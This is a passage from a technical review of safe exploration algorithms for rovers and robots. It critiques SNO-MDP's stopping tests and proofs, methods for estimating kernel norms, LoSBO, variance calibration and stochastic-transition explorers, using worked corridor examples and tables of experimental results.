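Wachi and Sui separate the two tasks in their 2020 algorithm, SNO-MDP (safe near-optimal MDP). In the first step, the agent enlarges its safe set as SafeMDP does, but measures both reward and safety. In the second step, the safe set is fixed and the agent plans by solving the Bellman equation with upper bounds on reward. It no longer has to weigh safety against reward, because every state it may enter has already passed the safety test.

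The drawback is that the first step can take very long. In its basic form it ends only when SafeMDP would stop, even if the undecided states have little to offer. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test called ES² (early stopping of exploration of safety), which the agent runs after each expansion:

1. Take the optimistic safe set as the map.
2. Give every state inside the pessimistic safe set its lower reward bound, μ − bσ.
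3. Give every other state its upper reward bound, μ + bσ.
4. Find the best policy on this map, and list the state it moves to from each state in the pessimistic safe set.
5. If all the listed states are in the pessimistic safe set, stop exploring safety.

These rewards favour leaving the safe set as much as the intervals allow. If the best policy still stays inside, the agent has little reason to explore further. In the corridor, the reward is 0.00 at cell 1 and 2.27 at cell 3, so the best policy leaves the safe set and exploration continues.

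The printed definition of the list needs correcting in code because it includes only states that *every* safe state leads to. Usually no such state exists, so the list would be empty. An empty list passes the test, so exploration would stop immediately.

### A more practical stopping test

ES² is slow to stop because it treats every undecided state as if it were safe. For the policy to stay in cell 2 of the corridor, the lower reward bound there would have to be about 2.9, nearly three prior standard deviations above the mean.

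The practical version, P-ES², weights each state by its probability of being safe, p(s) = Φ((μ(s) − h)/σ(s)), where μ and σ are those of the safety function. With probability 1 − p(s), a move to s ends in an artificial state with no reward and no way out. The values satisfy

V(s) = max p(s') · [r'(s') + γV(s')],

where r' is the reward from steps 2 and 3 of ES². In the corridor, p is 0.86 at cell 3, 0.74 at cell 4 and 0.70 at cell 5. The value of leaving cell 2 falls from 29.1 to 8.5, so a lower reward bound of about 0.86 there would be enough to end exploration.

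Much of this reduction arises because the formula unrealistically applies p again at every step. If cell 3 is safe with probability 0.86, the formula gives an agent that stays there for ten steps a survival probability of 0.21. In reality g(3) is fixed, so if the cell is safe once, it is safe every time. P-ES² therefore undervalues undecided states and can stop too early. This reduces reward but does not endanger the agent, because neither test affects which states it may enter. Wachi and Sui offer no proof that P-ES² finds a nearly optimal policy.

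### The Mars comparison

Wachi and Sui compared the methods on a Martian grid of 40 by 30 squares with a smooth, randomly generated reward. The figures are total rewards relative to an agent that knows both functions:

| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
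| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |

SNO-MDP's improvement over the 2018 method, SafeExpOpt-MDP, comes from early stopping, since SNO-MDP did worse than that method without it. The ranking also depends on the length of the run, because the reward missed during safety exploration lowers the totals, and this matters less in a longer run.

No method took an unsafe action, so the table cannot show which is safest. It also gives a single figure per method for one map, with no measure of spread, so the 0.03 gap between the two stopping tests may not be meaningful.

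On synthetic 20-by-20 grids, SNO-MDP reached the optimal reward per step after switching to its second stage, and P-ES² got there sooner than ES². SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck at a local optimum when its safe region had not grown enough. Again, no method took an unsafe action, but the agent could measure neighbouring squares before entering them, which made this task easier than the corridor task.

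### Testing the near-optimality proof

Wachi and Sui state that after enough steps, the policy's value is within

V_max · δ + (b/2)√(C Γ/t) / (1 − γ)

of the best safely achievable value, where V_max is the highest possible total reward and t is the number of steps taken by the end of safety exploration. The proof has two parts. First, the optimistic value J is at least as high as the best achievable value, which is correct if the intervals hold and the safe set is complete. Second, J exceeds the policy's true value by only a small amount. This relies on their Lemma 6, which states that at every state

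σ(s) ≤ ½√(C Γ/t).

The lemma's proof only cites a lemma of Chowdhury and Gopalan, which does not support it. The cited lemma bounds the *sum* of the standard deviations at the states the agent measured, each taken just before the measurement. Dividing by the number of measurements bounds their average, but this does not bound the standard deviation at a state the agent never measured.

The corridor is a counterexample to Lemma 6. Suppose the agent has taken 1,000 reward readings, all in cells 0 and 1. Lemma 6 bounds the standard deviation by 0.11 everywhere, but at cell 2, which is in the safe set, it is 0.30. More readings in cells 0 and 1 would hardly reduce it.

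The lemma would hold if the agent always measured the state with the most uncertain reward. No state's final standard deviation could then exceed that of any measured state just before its measurement, so it could not exceed the average of those values either. But SNO-MDP chooses destinations by how uncertain their safety is in the first step and by their upper reward bound in the second. An optimistic agent leaves the rewards of unpromising states uncertain, and Iwazaki bases the sharper regret bound on this behaviour.

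The proof also assumes that the gap between the upper bound and the true reward is at most bσ, but it can be as large as 2bσ. Correcting this only doubles one term. The more serious error is easy to avoid because the loss depends on the uncertainty only along the planned path. If a plan falls short of the best by more than ε, some state on its path must have 2bσ > (1 − γ)ε. With b = 3, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that state's standard deviation is above 0.017, so a reading there provides at least 0.014 nats of information. Since Γ for 10,000 readings is at most 36.1, the agent can take at most about 2,600 of them at such states.

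This argument gives a weaker guarantee than the one stated. The agent could still make poor plans late in the run, but only a limited number of times. A complete proof would also have to cover plans that change before the agent reaches the uncertain state.

### A gap in the proof for early stopping

The theorem for ES² has a further problem. Once the test succeeds, the agent plans only over the states on the list from step 4, not the whole safe set. Wachi and Sui argue that the optimistic value of this restricted plan is at least as high as the best achievable value. But the list comes from a policy that uses lower reward bounds for safe states, so it can leave out the best state.

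Suppose a wall closes off cells 3 to 5. The corridor then has three cells, all in the safe set, and the test succeeds at once. The lower reward bounds are −0.09, 0.00 and −0.71, so the best policy on the test's map moves to cell 1 from either side and stays there. Cell 1 is the only state on the list, and the agent never enters cell 2, although that cell's upper reward bound is 1.32. If r(2) is 1, the best achievable total is 10, but the restricted plan has an optimistic value of only 5.9.

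Planning over the whole safe set after stopping would fix this example. A more reliable rule is to plan with upper reward bounds over the entire optimistic safe set, and to explore safety only when that plan leaves the pessimistic safe set. If the plan stays inside, the path bound applies to it. GoOSE would behave much like this if an optimistic planner chose its targets. The fault matters little when the agent already knows the rewards in its safe set well, which may be why ES² did well in the experiments.

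### Rewards from fixed data

The case for optimism depends on the agent measuring the reward in the state it chooses. Suppose the rover's reward sensor breaks, but the rover can still drive. If the rover goes to a state because the upper bound on reward there is high, it may stay indefinitely without discovering that the reward is low.

With no further data, the cautious choice is the state x with the highest *lower* bound. If the intervals hold,

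r(x) ≥ μ(x) − bσ(x) ≥ μ(x*) − bσ(x*) ≥ r(x*) − 2bσ(x*).

The loss is again at most 2bσ, but σ is now evaluated at the best state instead of the chosen one. The loss is small if the existing data cover the best state well, even if they cover the others poorly. In the corridor, the agent would stay in cell 1, where the lower bound is 0.00, and avoid cell 2, where it is −0.71.

If the prior is right and only the expected total reward matters, the best plan for fixed data instead uses the posterior mean, which is slightly higher at cell 2 (0.305) than at cell 1 (0.295). Pessimism gives up some average reward in return for a guarantee. It also protects against a wrong prior, because a planner that searches many states for the highest estimate tends to find an overestimate. If 1,000 states have the same true reward and their estimates are independent and unbiased with a standard error of 0.34,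 the highest estimate is about 1.1 too high on average. A correct prior shrinks the estimates enough to compensate, but a wrong one may not.

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) analyses pessimistic value iteration, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty each time it updates the value of a state and action. The paper also includes a version for kernels. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) extends the approach to unknown transitions modelled with a kernel, and its guarantee does not require data on everything the agent could do.

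Rewards are often more expensive to record than movements, since a person may have to assign them. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine N₁ recorded runs that include rewards with N₂ runs that do not. Their method fits a kernel model to the known rewards, subtracts an uncertainty penalty, uses the result to fill in the missing rewards, and then runs pessimistic value iteration. For runs of H steps and a kernel with d features, the loss is at most of the order of

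H√(d/N₁) + H^(5/2)√(d/N₂),

leaving out logarithmic factors. Additional runs without rewards shrink only the second term, so they cannot make up for having too few rewards. The bound also assumes that the data cover all the policies under consideration, which is more than the pessimistic argument itself requires.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) applies pessimism to rewards inferred from people's choices and gives guarantees for functions in an RKHS. The division between optimism for online learning and pessimism for offline learning is still standard, and *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) uses it to organize its review of earlier research.

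Many agents fall between the two cases because they can still collect data but have limited time to use it. In the corridor, one reward reading in cell 2 would raise the expected reward of each later step by about 0.12, since the agent could then choose the better of cells 1 and 2. Without discounting, that reading adds about 12 to the expected total reward if 100 steps remain afterwards, and nothing if it comes on the last step. A fixed multiplier of 3 gives the same bonus however many steps remain, so a rover near the end of its mission should reduce the bonus for uncertain rewards.

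## Checking whether the bounds hold, and what to do when they do not

Every safety decision so far has depended on a kernel, a noise level and a multiplier that the designer supplied. The corridor shows what a wrong setting can do. Suppose the safety readings are still 1.0 in cell 0 and 0.8 in cell 1, and b is still 2, but the designer assumes a different lengthscale:

| Assumed lengthscale | Lower bound, cell 2 | Lower bound, cell 3 | Probability that cell 3 is unsafe | Log marginal likelihood |
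|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.19 | −1.92 | 29% | −2.15 |
| 2 | −0.19 | −1.13 | 14% | −1.63 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.27 | 0.4% | −1.23 |

Changing the lengthscale from 2 to 4 raises the lower bound at cell 3 from −1.13 to −0.27. The new bound is above the threshold of −0.5, so the agent treats the cell as safe without any new evidence, even though it is two moves beyond the data. If the correct lengthscale is 2, the cell has a 14 percent chance of being unsafe, and g(3) has a 23 percent chance of lying below the new bound of −0.27, instead of the expected 2.3 percent.

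The mistake does not show up in the readings, because maximum likelihood again favours the longer lengthscale. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes antenna tilt and beam width, describes the same trade-off, in which a longer lengthscale leads to more exploration but raises the risk of choosing unsafe settings.

### Constant multipliers and the unknown norm

Even with the right kernel, the multiplier may be wrong. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they know of replaces the proven multiplier with a heuristic, such as a constant of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the safety guarantee. The designer can't find a good constant by trial and error, because the trials have to be safe too.

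Computing the multiplier properly requires B, the limit on the RKHS norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody can currently derive a reliable limit from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know how steep the ground can be or how much current a motor can take, but there is no general way to convert such facts into a value for B. Mathematicians can describe the norm in several ways, for example as a kind of energy that penalises rapid variation, but these descriptions don't determine B either.

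To see how much this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and checked the intervals with b = 2. On average, the function left the interval at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so b = 2 must work almost always for some functions and fail most of the time for others.

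They then ran the algorithms 10,000 times on each function, with 20 steps per run. Final performance is measured on a scale from 0 percent at the safety threshold to 100 percent at the function's maximum.

| Safety rule | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, b = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
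| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The failure probability δ was 1 percent. With B = 2.5, the average rate of unsafe runs was within that limit, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and on the worst one the rate was 13 times too high. These functions are a hard test for b = 2 because, far from any data, a function with norm 10 can reach a value of 10, while the interval extends only to 2. Smoother functions would cause fewer failures, but a designer who doesn't know the norm doesn't know which kind the agent faces.

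A very large B is safe but prevents more runs from getting started. Doubling B from its correct value more than doubled the share of runs that never did. These tests compute the multiplier with the data-dependent formula, including the factor 1/√λ missing from the 2021 formula. The version printed for use in the algorithm counts the log determinant twice, which makes the interval wider than necessary but not unsafe.

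### LoSBO: a slope limit and a noise limit

The last row of the table is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO). It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the noise, but no norm. After a reading y at state s', it admits every state s with

y − E − L d(s, s') ≥ h.

The proof is that the true value at s' is at least y − E, and g can fall by at most L d(s, s') between s' and s. If the limits E and L are correct, every admitted state is certain to be safe, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee holds only with high probability. The GP is still used to choose where to measure but does not affect safety, so the designer can tune b and the lengthscale freely. A rover would also have to check that it can reach each admitted state and return from it.

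Suppose the noise in the corridor never exceeds 0.2 and L = 1. The bound at cell 2 is 0.8 − 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, so the agent may enter. The bound at cell 3 is −1.4, which is too low. The experiments used a more cautious rule, with E equal to twice the noise limit. This guarantees that even the *readings* in admitted states stay above the threshold, so noise can't trigger a false emergency stop. The cautious rule would lower the bound at cell 2 to −0.6 and keep the agent out.

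LoSBO did well in the comparison partly because its inputs were nearly ideal. The researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10 percent, and they knew the noise limit exactly. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L is about as hard to estimate as the norm. L is at least easier to interpret, because a geologist can say how steep a region is likely to be.

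The noise limit E causes a different problem, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and E is 0.2, about 2.3 percent of readings are too high by more than E, and the chance of at least one such reading in 100 is 90 percent. LoSBO never removes a state it has admitted, so one such reading can cause it to admit an unsafe state permanently. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that in some cases it does not.

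Its main advantage is that a wrong kernel cannot make it unsafe. In another test, SafeOpt was given the correct norm but a lengthscale four times too long, and 12.57 percent of its runs were unsafe. When the lengthscale was right, using a squared-exponential kernel for functions generated from a rougher Matérn kernel made little difference to performance.

### Estimating the norm from data

Another option is to estimate B from the readings, but finitely many readings give only a lower limit on the norm. For the corridor's two safety readings, that limit is 1.02. A function that would have produced the same two readings but drops to −0.6 in cell 2 has a norm of at least 3.79.

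Tokmak and colleagues deal with this by simulating functions that could have produced the data:

1. Generate many random functions that agree with the readings up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of kernels, in which the readings determine some weights and the rest are random.
2. Calculate the norm of each function and sort the norms.
3. Discard some of the largest and use the highest remaining norm as B. A binomial formula limits how many the program may discard. With 1,000 functions and the paper's settings, the limit is just under 80.

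A neural network provides a second estimate, which can raise B but never lower it. Let q be the accepted probability that B is too small. The paper proves that, with a chosen confidence over the random functions, the agent stays safe throughout with probability at least (1 − q)(1 − δ). The experiments use q = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe is only about 89 percent.

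The proof assumes that the norm of the unknown function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. The paper acknowledges that this imposes a prior on the unknown function. Instead of guessing B, the designer has to choose how many kernels to add and how large their weights can be, which largely determines the norms. The guarantee is then an average over that prior and doesn't hold for every function separately.

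In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low only twice. But these functions were also random sums of kernels, and the test used readings from across the whole domain, which a safe explorer can't collect. In a one-dimensional example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe choices with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in time with B = 25, while the new method stayed safe and found it. The method also improved the balancing controller of a real pendulum in 30 iterations, all safe.

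For efficiency, the program estimates a separate norm in small regions around each reading. Tokmak and colleagues argue that the norm outside the current safe set is not needed, since functions tend to be rough in unsafe places. But the agent uses B to judge states that are not yet in the safe set, so B must also hold for those states. For example, an accurate norm for cells 0 and 1 would not be enough to establish that cell 2 is safe to enter.

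The main text also adds σₙ² to the diagonal of the kernel matrix but uses a multiplier that is correct only when σₙ is added instead. In the corridor with B = 2, this mismatch gives a lower bound of −0.52 at cell 2, compared with −0.99 if both formulas use σₙ.

A more accurate method is available when measurements are safe everywhere and free of noise. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) measure a function on finer and finer grids and compute the norm of the smoothest function through each set of points. These norms rise towards the true norm at a predictable rate, so they can fit a curve to the norms and extrapolate to estimate the true one.

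The paper tested its upper-limit version in 16 cases with a known norm. The estimate was high enough in 15 cases and too low by 0.00007 in the other. The method needs up to 513 points even in one dimension and doesn't cover the squared-exponential kernel, so the corridor agent could not use it. A designer could apply it to a simulator, but B would then depend on how well the simulator reproduces the real function's roughness.

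### Unknown kernel settings

All these norm estimates assume that the kernel is known. Stenger and colleagues cite safety violations reported in 2019 that were caused by misspecified GP settings, and note that many later projects kept their settings fixed for this reason. They add that it isn't always clear how to choose the settings for a truly unknown function.

A wrong lengthscale can also invalidate B, because B is only meaningful for a specific kernel. On a continuous domain, a function with a finite norm under a short squared-exponential lengthscale may have no finite norm under a longer one.

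One response is to gradually shorten the lengthscale and raise B during the run, so that the model eventually includes the true function. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the 2019 work behind this idea does not guarantee safety or a time by which the model will include the true function.

A safer approach is to consider several lengthscales from the start. If the designer gives lengthscales of 1, 2 and 4 equal prior probability, the two safety readings change those probabilities to 19, 32 and 48 percent. The probability that cell 3 is unsafe, averaged over the three lengthscales and weighted by these probabilities, is 10 percent. The agent would therefore stay out, although it would enter if it used only the most probable lengthscale. For cell 2 the average is 2.8 percent, almost all of it from the shortest lengthscale.

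The agent can also use the lowest of the three lower bounds. It then doesn't need to assign probabilities, but the bound keeps it out of cell 2 by a wide margin. Both approaches protect the agent only if the list includes a short enough lengthscale.

### Noise that is not Gaussian

Sensors can produce outliers, drift, or become less accurate in some places. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, derive intervals for several kinds of noise by separating two sources of error. The half-width at a state is

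B √(σ² − λwᵀw) + (noise term),

where w again holds the weights that the posterior mean gives to the readings. The first part is the largest error that could remain without noise, and the second depends on what the designer knows about the noise. For cell 2, with B = 2, δ = 0.05 and one planned batch of two readings, the results are:

| What the designer knows about the noise | Noise term | Lower bound at cell 2 |
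|---|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.57 | −0.68 |
| Only that the standard deviation is at most 0.1 | 2.52 | −2.63 |

Extreme readings are much harder to rule out when only the standard deviation is known. The first bound is tighter than the −0.77 from the earlier formula for planned measurements. The proof also assumes fixed measurement locations, so it covers only batches planned in advance, although the paper mentions safe optimisation as an application.

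The method also allows for correlated noise, which the usual posterior ignores. If 50 readings in a cell each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and their errors are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.014. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.071, and more readings would hardly reduce it. An agent that assumed independence would then underestimate the standard error by a factor of about five.

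*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) also allows noise that varies from place to place and has heavy tails. Its program draws many samples from the noise distribution and uses the largest as a limit for the next reading. The designer must therefore be able to simulate the noise, and must also know the norm.

This method assumes each error could be as large as the limit, so the noise part of b grows with the square root of the number of readings. With a limit of 0.3 and λ = 0.01, the noise part would be about 30 after 100 readings. The guarantee also allows a separate chance of failure at each step, and these chances add up over a run. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) likewise states its safety theorem per iteration, so designers need to check whether a guarantee covers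 the whole run.

### Why held-out readings can be misleading

The usual way to test a statistical model is to set aside some data, fit the model to the rest, and count how often its intervals contain the held-out values. This test can miss the mistake described at the start of this section.

Suppose the true lengthscale is 2, but the agent uses 4. It has taken ten readings in each of cells 0 and 1, and the designer has set aside further readings from the same two cells. The model predicts each held-out reading with a standard deviation of 0.105, which is almost exactly right. About 95 percent of the held-out readings fall within two standard deviations of the prediction, so the model passes the check.

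At cell 3, the model's standard deviation is 0.25, while its actual error has a standard deviation of 0.84. Across functions drawn with the true lengthscale, the interval contains g(3) only 45 percent of the time. In a cell with many readings, the estimate is close to their average regardless of the kernel, and most of the remaining error is noise. Two cells further on, the estimate is an extrapolation that depends heavily on the lengthscale.

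Holding out whole cells is a better test. The designer can fit the model without the outermost explored cells and predict them from the others, which imitates the decision the agent has to make. But the agent judged even these cells safe enough to enter, so they contain few steep drops. Behaviour can change abruptly at the edge of the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its error by a constant at each step. The error dies away if the constant is 0.9999 but grows without limit if it is 1.0001.

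### Does rescaling the variance preserve the guarantee?

If held-out intervals are too narrow, designers often widen all of them by the same factor. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) multiply the variance by a factor of at least 1, chosen so that the nominal 95 percent intervals contain at least 95 percent of the held-out values. They say this "preserves the guarantee" if the calibration uses held-out data and the designer recalculates the factor only between runs.

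If the guarantee was already valid, widening the intervals by a factor chosen on held-out data keeps it valid, because the wider intervals still contain the true function. Any other factor of at least 1 would also keep it valid. If the guarantee was not valid, rescaling doesn't restore it, because the factor only ensures that the intervals cover 95 percent of the held-out points, while the guarantee requires them to contain the true function at all states and steps simultaneously.

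In the corridor example, the intervals already cover the held-out readings at the right rate, so the factor is 1 and their widths stay the same. Yet the interval for g(3) would have to be 3.3 times as wide to contain it 95 percent of the time. Calibration can support a guarantee for a new state drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but a safe explorer deliberately chooses states unlike those it has measured.

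In the paper's experiments on a simulated two-dimensional system, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained only 37 percent of test values during the first three iterations. If the errors were Gaussian, the model's standard deviation was about four times too small, and intervals using the paper's multiplier of about 2.5 would have covered only 47 percent of them. The system still violated no constraints in 12 iterations, which suggests that the task left room for error.

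A single factor can also hide a local problem. For three connected water tanks, a squared-exponential kernel gave coverages of 99.6, 54.3 and 97.1 percent. Pooling them gives 84 percent, which obscures how poor the coverage is in the second tank. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that underestimated variance can make the safe set too optimistic, and they recommend checking coverage regularly. Rescaling is a reasonable extra precaution, but if the factor is well above 1, the designer should also question the kernel.

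### A checking procedure

No single test is enough, so the designer should combine several, some before the run and some during it:

1. **Simulate from the wrong model.** Generate functions with half the assumed lengthscale, a rougher kernel, sudden drops or heavier noise. Run the whole agent on them and count the runs that enter any unsafe state.
2. **Look at the worst case.** Report the failure rate for each simulated function as well as the average. An acceptable average can hide a function on which the agent often fails.
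3. **Hold out the edge.** Predict whole regions from their neighbours, and report coverage separately for each distance from the data.
4. **Check near the threshold.** Suppose 95 percent of 1,000 held-out intervals are correct, but 10 of the 50 misses are among the 40 states closest to the threshold. A quarter of the intervals are then wrong where the agent is most likely to make a mistake.
5. **Record forecasts.** Before each reading, save the predicted mean and standard deviation. Afterwards, calculate the standardised residual z = (y − μ)/√(σ² + σₙ²), and keep first visits separate from repeat visits.

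If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. The 30 safe pendulum trials are compatible with a failure rate of almost 10 percent per trial, and showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 trials without a failure. Running that many is only practical in simulation, where the result depends on the simulator's accuracy.

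The residuals in step 5 can be used to detect a wrong lengthscale during the run. If g is drawn from the assumed prior and the noise is as assumed, the residuals are independent standard Gaussian values, however the agent chooses where to measure. With an assumed lengthscale of 4 and a true one of 2, the squared residual on first entering cell 2 averages 2.8 instead of 1. A single visit isn't enough to detect this, because the residual would exceed 1.96 in absolute value only about a quarter of the time. With ten such visits in unrelated places, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect the error about 78 percent of the time.

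Including repeat visits would hide this signal. Ten first visits add about 18 to the expected sum of squared residuals, but with 1,000 readings the sum has a standard deviation of about 45 even if the model is correct.

The sum of squared residuals also provides a check on B. It equals yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y, and if the norm of g is at most B, then

yᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹y ≤ B² + Σnᵢ²/σₙ²,

where nᵢ is the error in reading i. This holds because the left side is the lowest value that any function can achieve for its squared norm plus its squared misfit to the data divided by σₙ², and g is one such function. For three readings with Gaussian noise, the last term is below 11.3 with probability 99 percent. If B = 2 and the agent reads −1 in cell 2, the left side is 18.7, while the limit is 15.3. The norm limit, the kernel or the noise level is therefore probably wrong. An agent that repeats this check after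 every reading has to divide its false-alarm rate among the checks.

The other important alarm is an empty intersection of successive intervals. After either alarm, the agent should stop entering unvisited cells, even those classified as safe, because the suspect model classified them. It should return to the initial safe set through cells it has already visited without harm. There it can take repeated readings to check the noise level, while the designer considers shorter lengthscales and a larger B. Once the designer has changed the settings, the agent should restart the intersection and classify every unvisited cell again. If none is classified as safe, it has to stay within the cells it has visited until it gets better information, such as an orbital image or readings from a sensor that can measure ahead.

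## Extending the method to unknown dynamics and large state spaces

The grid-world methods assume that the agent knows exactly where each move leads, that it can list every state, and that it gets a numerical safety reading wherever it goes. These assumptions often fail in practice. A rover on loose sand slides, so its moves are partly random. The joint angles and speeds of a robot arm vary continuously, and its designer may not know exactly how it responds to a motor command. A robot that sees only camera images has no direct reading of g. Researchers have developed methods that address each problem, but these usually give a weaker guarantee or require a new assumption.

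Most of this work describes safety as a cost that must stay low, which makes the upper bound the pessimistic estimate.

### Random transitions

Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, extend GoOSE to moves with random outcomes. Their algorithm, S.S. Explorer, knows the probability of every outcome but not the safety function. With safety written as g ≥ h, it updates the pessimistic safe set as follows:

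1. List the states whose lower bound on g is at least h.
2. Keep a listed state only if some action there has a chance of leading to the current safe set, directly or through other kept states, and no chance of leaving the list. Shorten the list to the kept states and repeat until no more drop out.
3. Of these, keep the states that the agent can reach from the current safe set using only actions whose every possible outcome survived step 2.

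The same steps produce the optimistic set if step 1 uses upper bounds. From any state that remains after step 2, the agent can return with probability 1, but no fixed number of moves guarantees its return.

Suppose moves in the corridor overshoot by one cell 10 percent of the time. With b = 2, cell 2 passes the safety test but cell 3 does not. The agent is not allowed to step right from cell 1, because it might land in cell 3. It is allowed to step right from cell 0, which usually takes it to cell 1 and occasionally to cell 2. It can therefore enter cell 2 only by overshooting.

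The sets depend only on which outcomes are possible, so even a one-in-a-million chance of landing in cell 3 would rule out the move.

In continuous spaces, step 2 would reject every action, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and any action could lead anywhere. The continuous version of S.S. Explorer instead computes the mean and variance of g at the random landing point, and requires the mean minus b standard deviations to be at least h. It also drops the return condition, so the agent can get stuck.

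If the corridor were continuous and a step towards position 2 landed around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance would be the sum of the average posterior variance over the landing points, 0.147, and the variance of the posterior mean across them, 0.022. The lower bound would fall from −0.19 to −0.33, which still allows the agent to take the step. The printed variance formula subtracts the mean instead of its square, which would give a negative variance here.

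Shinde and colleagues compared S.S. Explorer with a version of GoOSE that checks the intended next state before every step:

| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 runs | GoOSE version | 35% | 65% |
| Grid, 80 runs | S.S. Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | GoOSE version | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| Continuous, 425 runs | S.S. Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
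| Continuous, 425 runs | S.S. Explorer, shrinking b | 88.5% | 9.9% |

The grid runs were deliberately difficult, since the agent moved in the intended direction only 35 percent of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. There were no failures in 80 runs, but the true failure rate could still be almost 4 percent. The paper attributes most violations in the continuous runs to poor GP settings.

The last row shows the effect of reducing b by 1 percent whenever the agent finds nowhere useful to go, down to a minimum of 1.45. At 1.45, a single lower bound has a 7 percent chance of being too high. More runs reach the goal, but the agent relaxes its safety standard when it has too little evidence.

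The same method can control a robot arm that has to push past unfamiliar containers without tipping them over. If the arm moves a container, earlier readings no longer match positions on the table, so the GP uses the arm's position relative to the container. Each container has its own GP, and the arm may go only where all of them predict safety. A container doesn't tilt until the arm touches it, so tilt alone would give no advance warning. The safety cost therefore also rises as the arm gets closer.

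The GoOSE version violated safety in 51 percent of 55 simulated runs, compared with 3.6 percent for S.S. Explorer. When S.S. Explorer assumed slightly more random motion, it had no violations, but its success rate fell from 82 to 76 percent. On a real robot arm, S.S. Explorer pushed through crisp cans weighted with rocks and foam in two layouts without tipping any too far. This shows that the method runs on hardware, but two layouts are too few to estimate how often it fails.

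### Unknown dynamics and compounding errors

S.S. Explorer still requires knowledge of the possible outcomes of each action. If the designer doesn't know them, the agent can learn the dynamics with GPs, one for each coordinate of the next state. Each GP takes the current state and action as input and is trained on the observed transitions.

The intervals now define a set of plausible models, which contains every function f that stays within b standard deviations of the posterior mean everywhere. For a given policy, each plausible model predicts a different trajectory. The pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost is the highest expected total cost under any plausible model, and the optimistic estimate of its return is the highest expected total reward.

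These estimates can be far apart even when every one-step prediction is accurate, because an error in one step changes the starting point of the next. If each prediction is off by at most 0.01 and the dynamics multiply an existing error by at most L, the error after t steps is at most 0.01 × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1)). Over 50 steps, this bound is 0.10 for L = 0.9, 0.50 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1. The error can grow even faster if the trajectory drifts away from the data, where one-step predictions are less accurate.

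As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ACTSAFE*, avoid this exponential growth by using the random noise in the system. Let σ_w be the standard deviation of that noise, d the number of state coordinates and C the highest cost of a single step. For a policy that runs for T steps, the expected total cost under any plausible model differs from the true one by at most

T C · E[Σ (1 + √d) b ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖ / σ_w],

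where ‖σ‖ combines the GPs' standard deviations for all coordinates and the sum runs over the steps of the true trajectory.

The proof replaces the plausible model with the true dynamics one step at a time. At each step, the two predictions for the next state are Gaussians with the same width but different centres. If the centres are close compared with σ_w, the two distributions overlap almost completely, and the part that doesn't overlap can change the remaining cost by at most TC.

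The bound grows with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially, but it is still very loose. With T = 50, C = 1, d = 2, b = 2 and a model uncertainty of 1 percent of the noise, it allows an error of 121, although the total cost can't exceed 50. The bound falls below 1 only if the model uncertainty is less than 0.01 percent of the noise. It is also useless for a nearly deterministic system, because σ_w is in its denominator.

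### ActSafe

The algorithm, ActSafe, keeps a set of safe policies instead of a set of safe states. It needs at least one safe policy to begin with, and the system resets after every episode. Each episode has two requirements:

- The policy's pessimistic cost must be within the budget.
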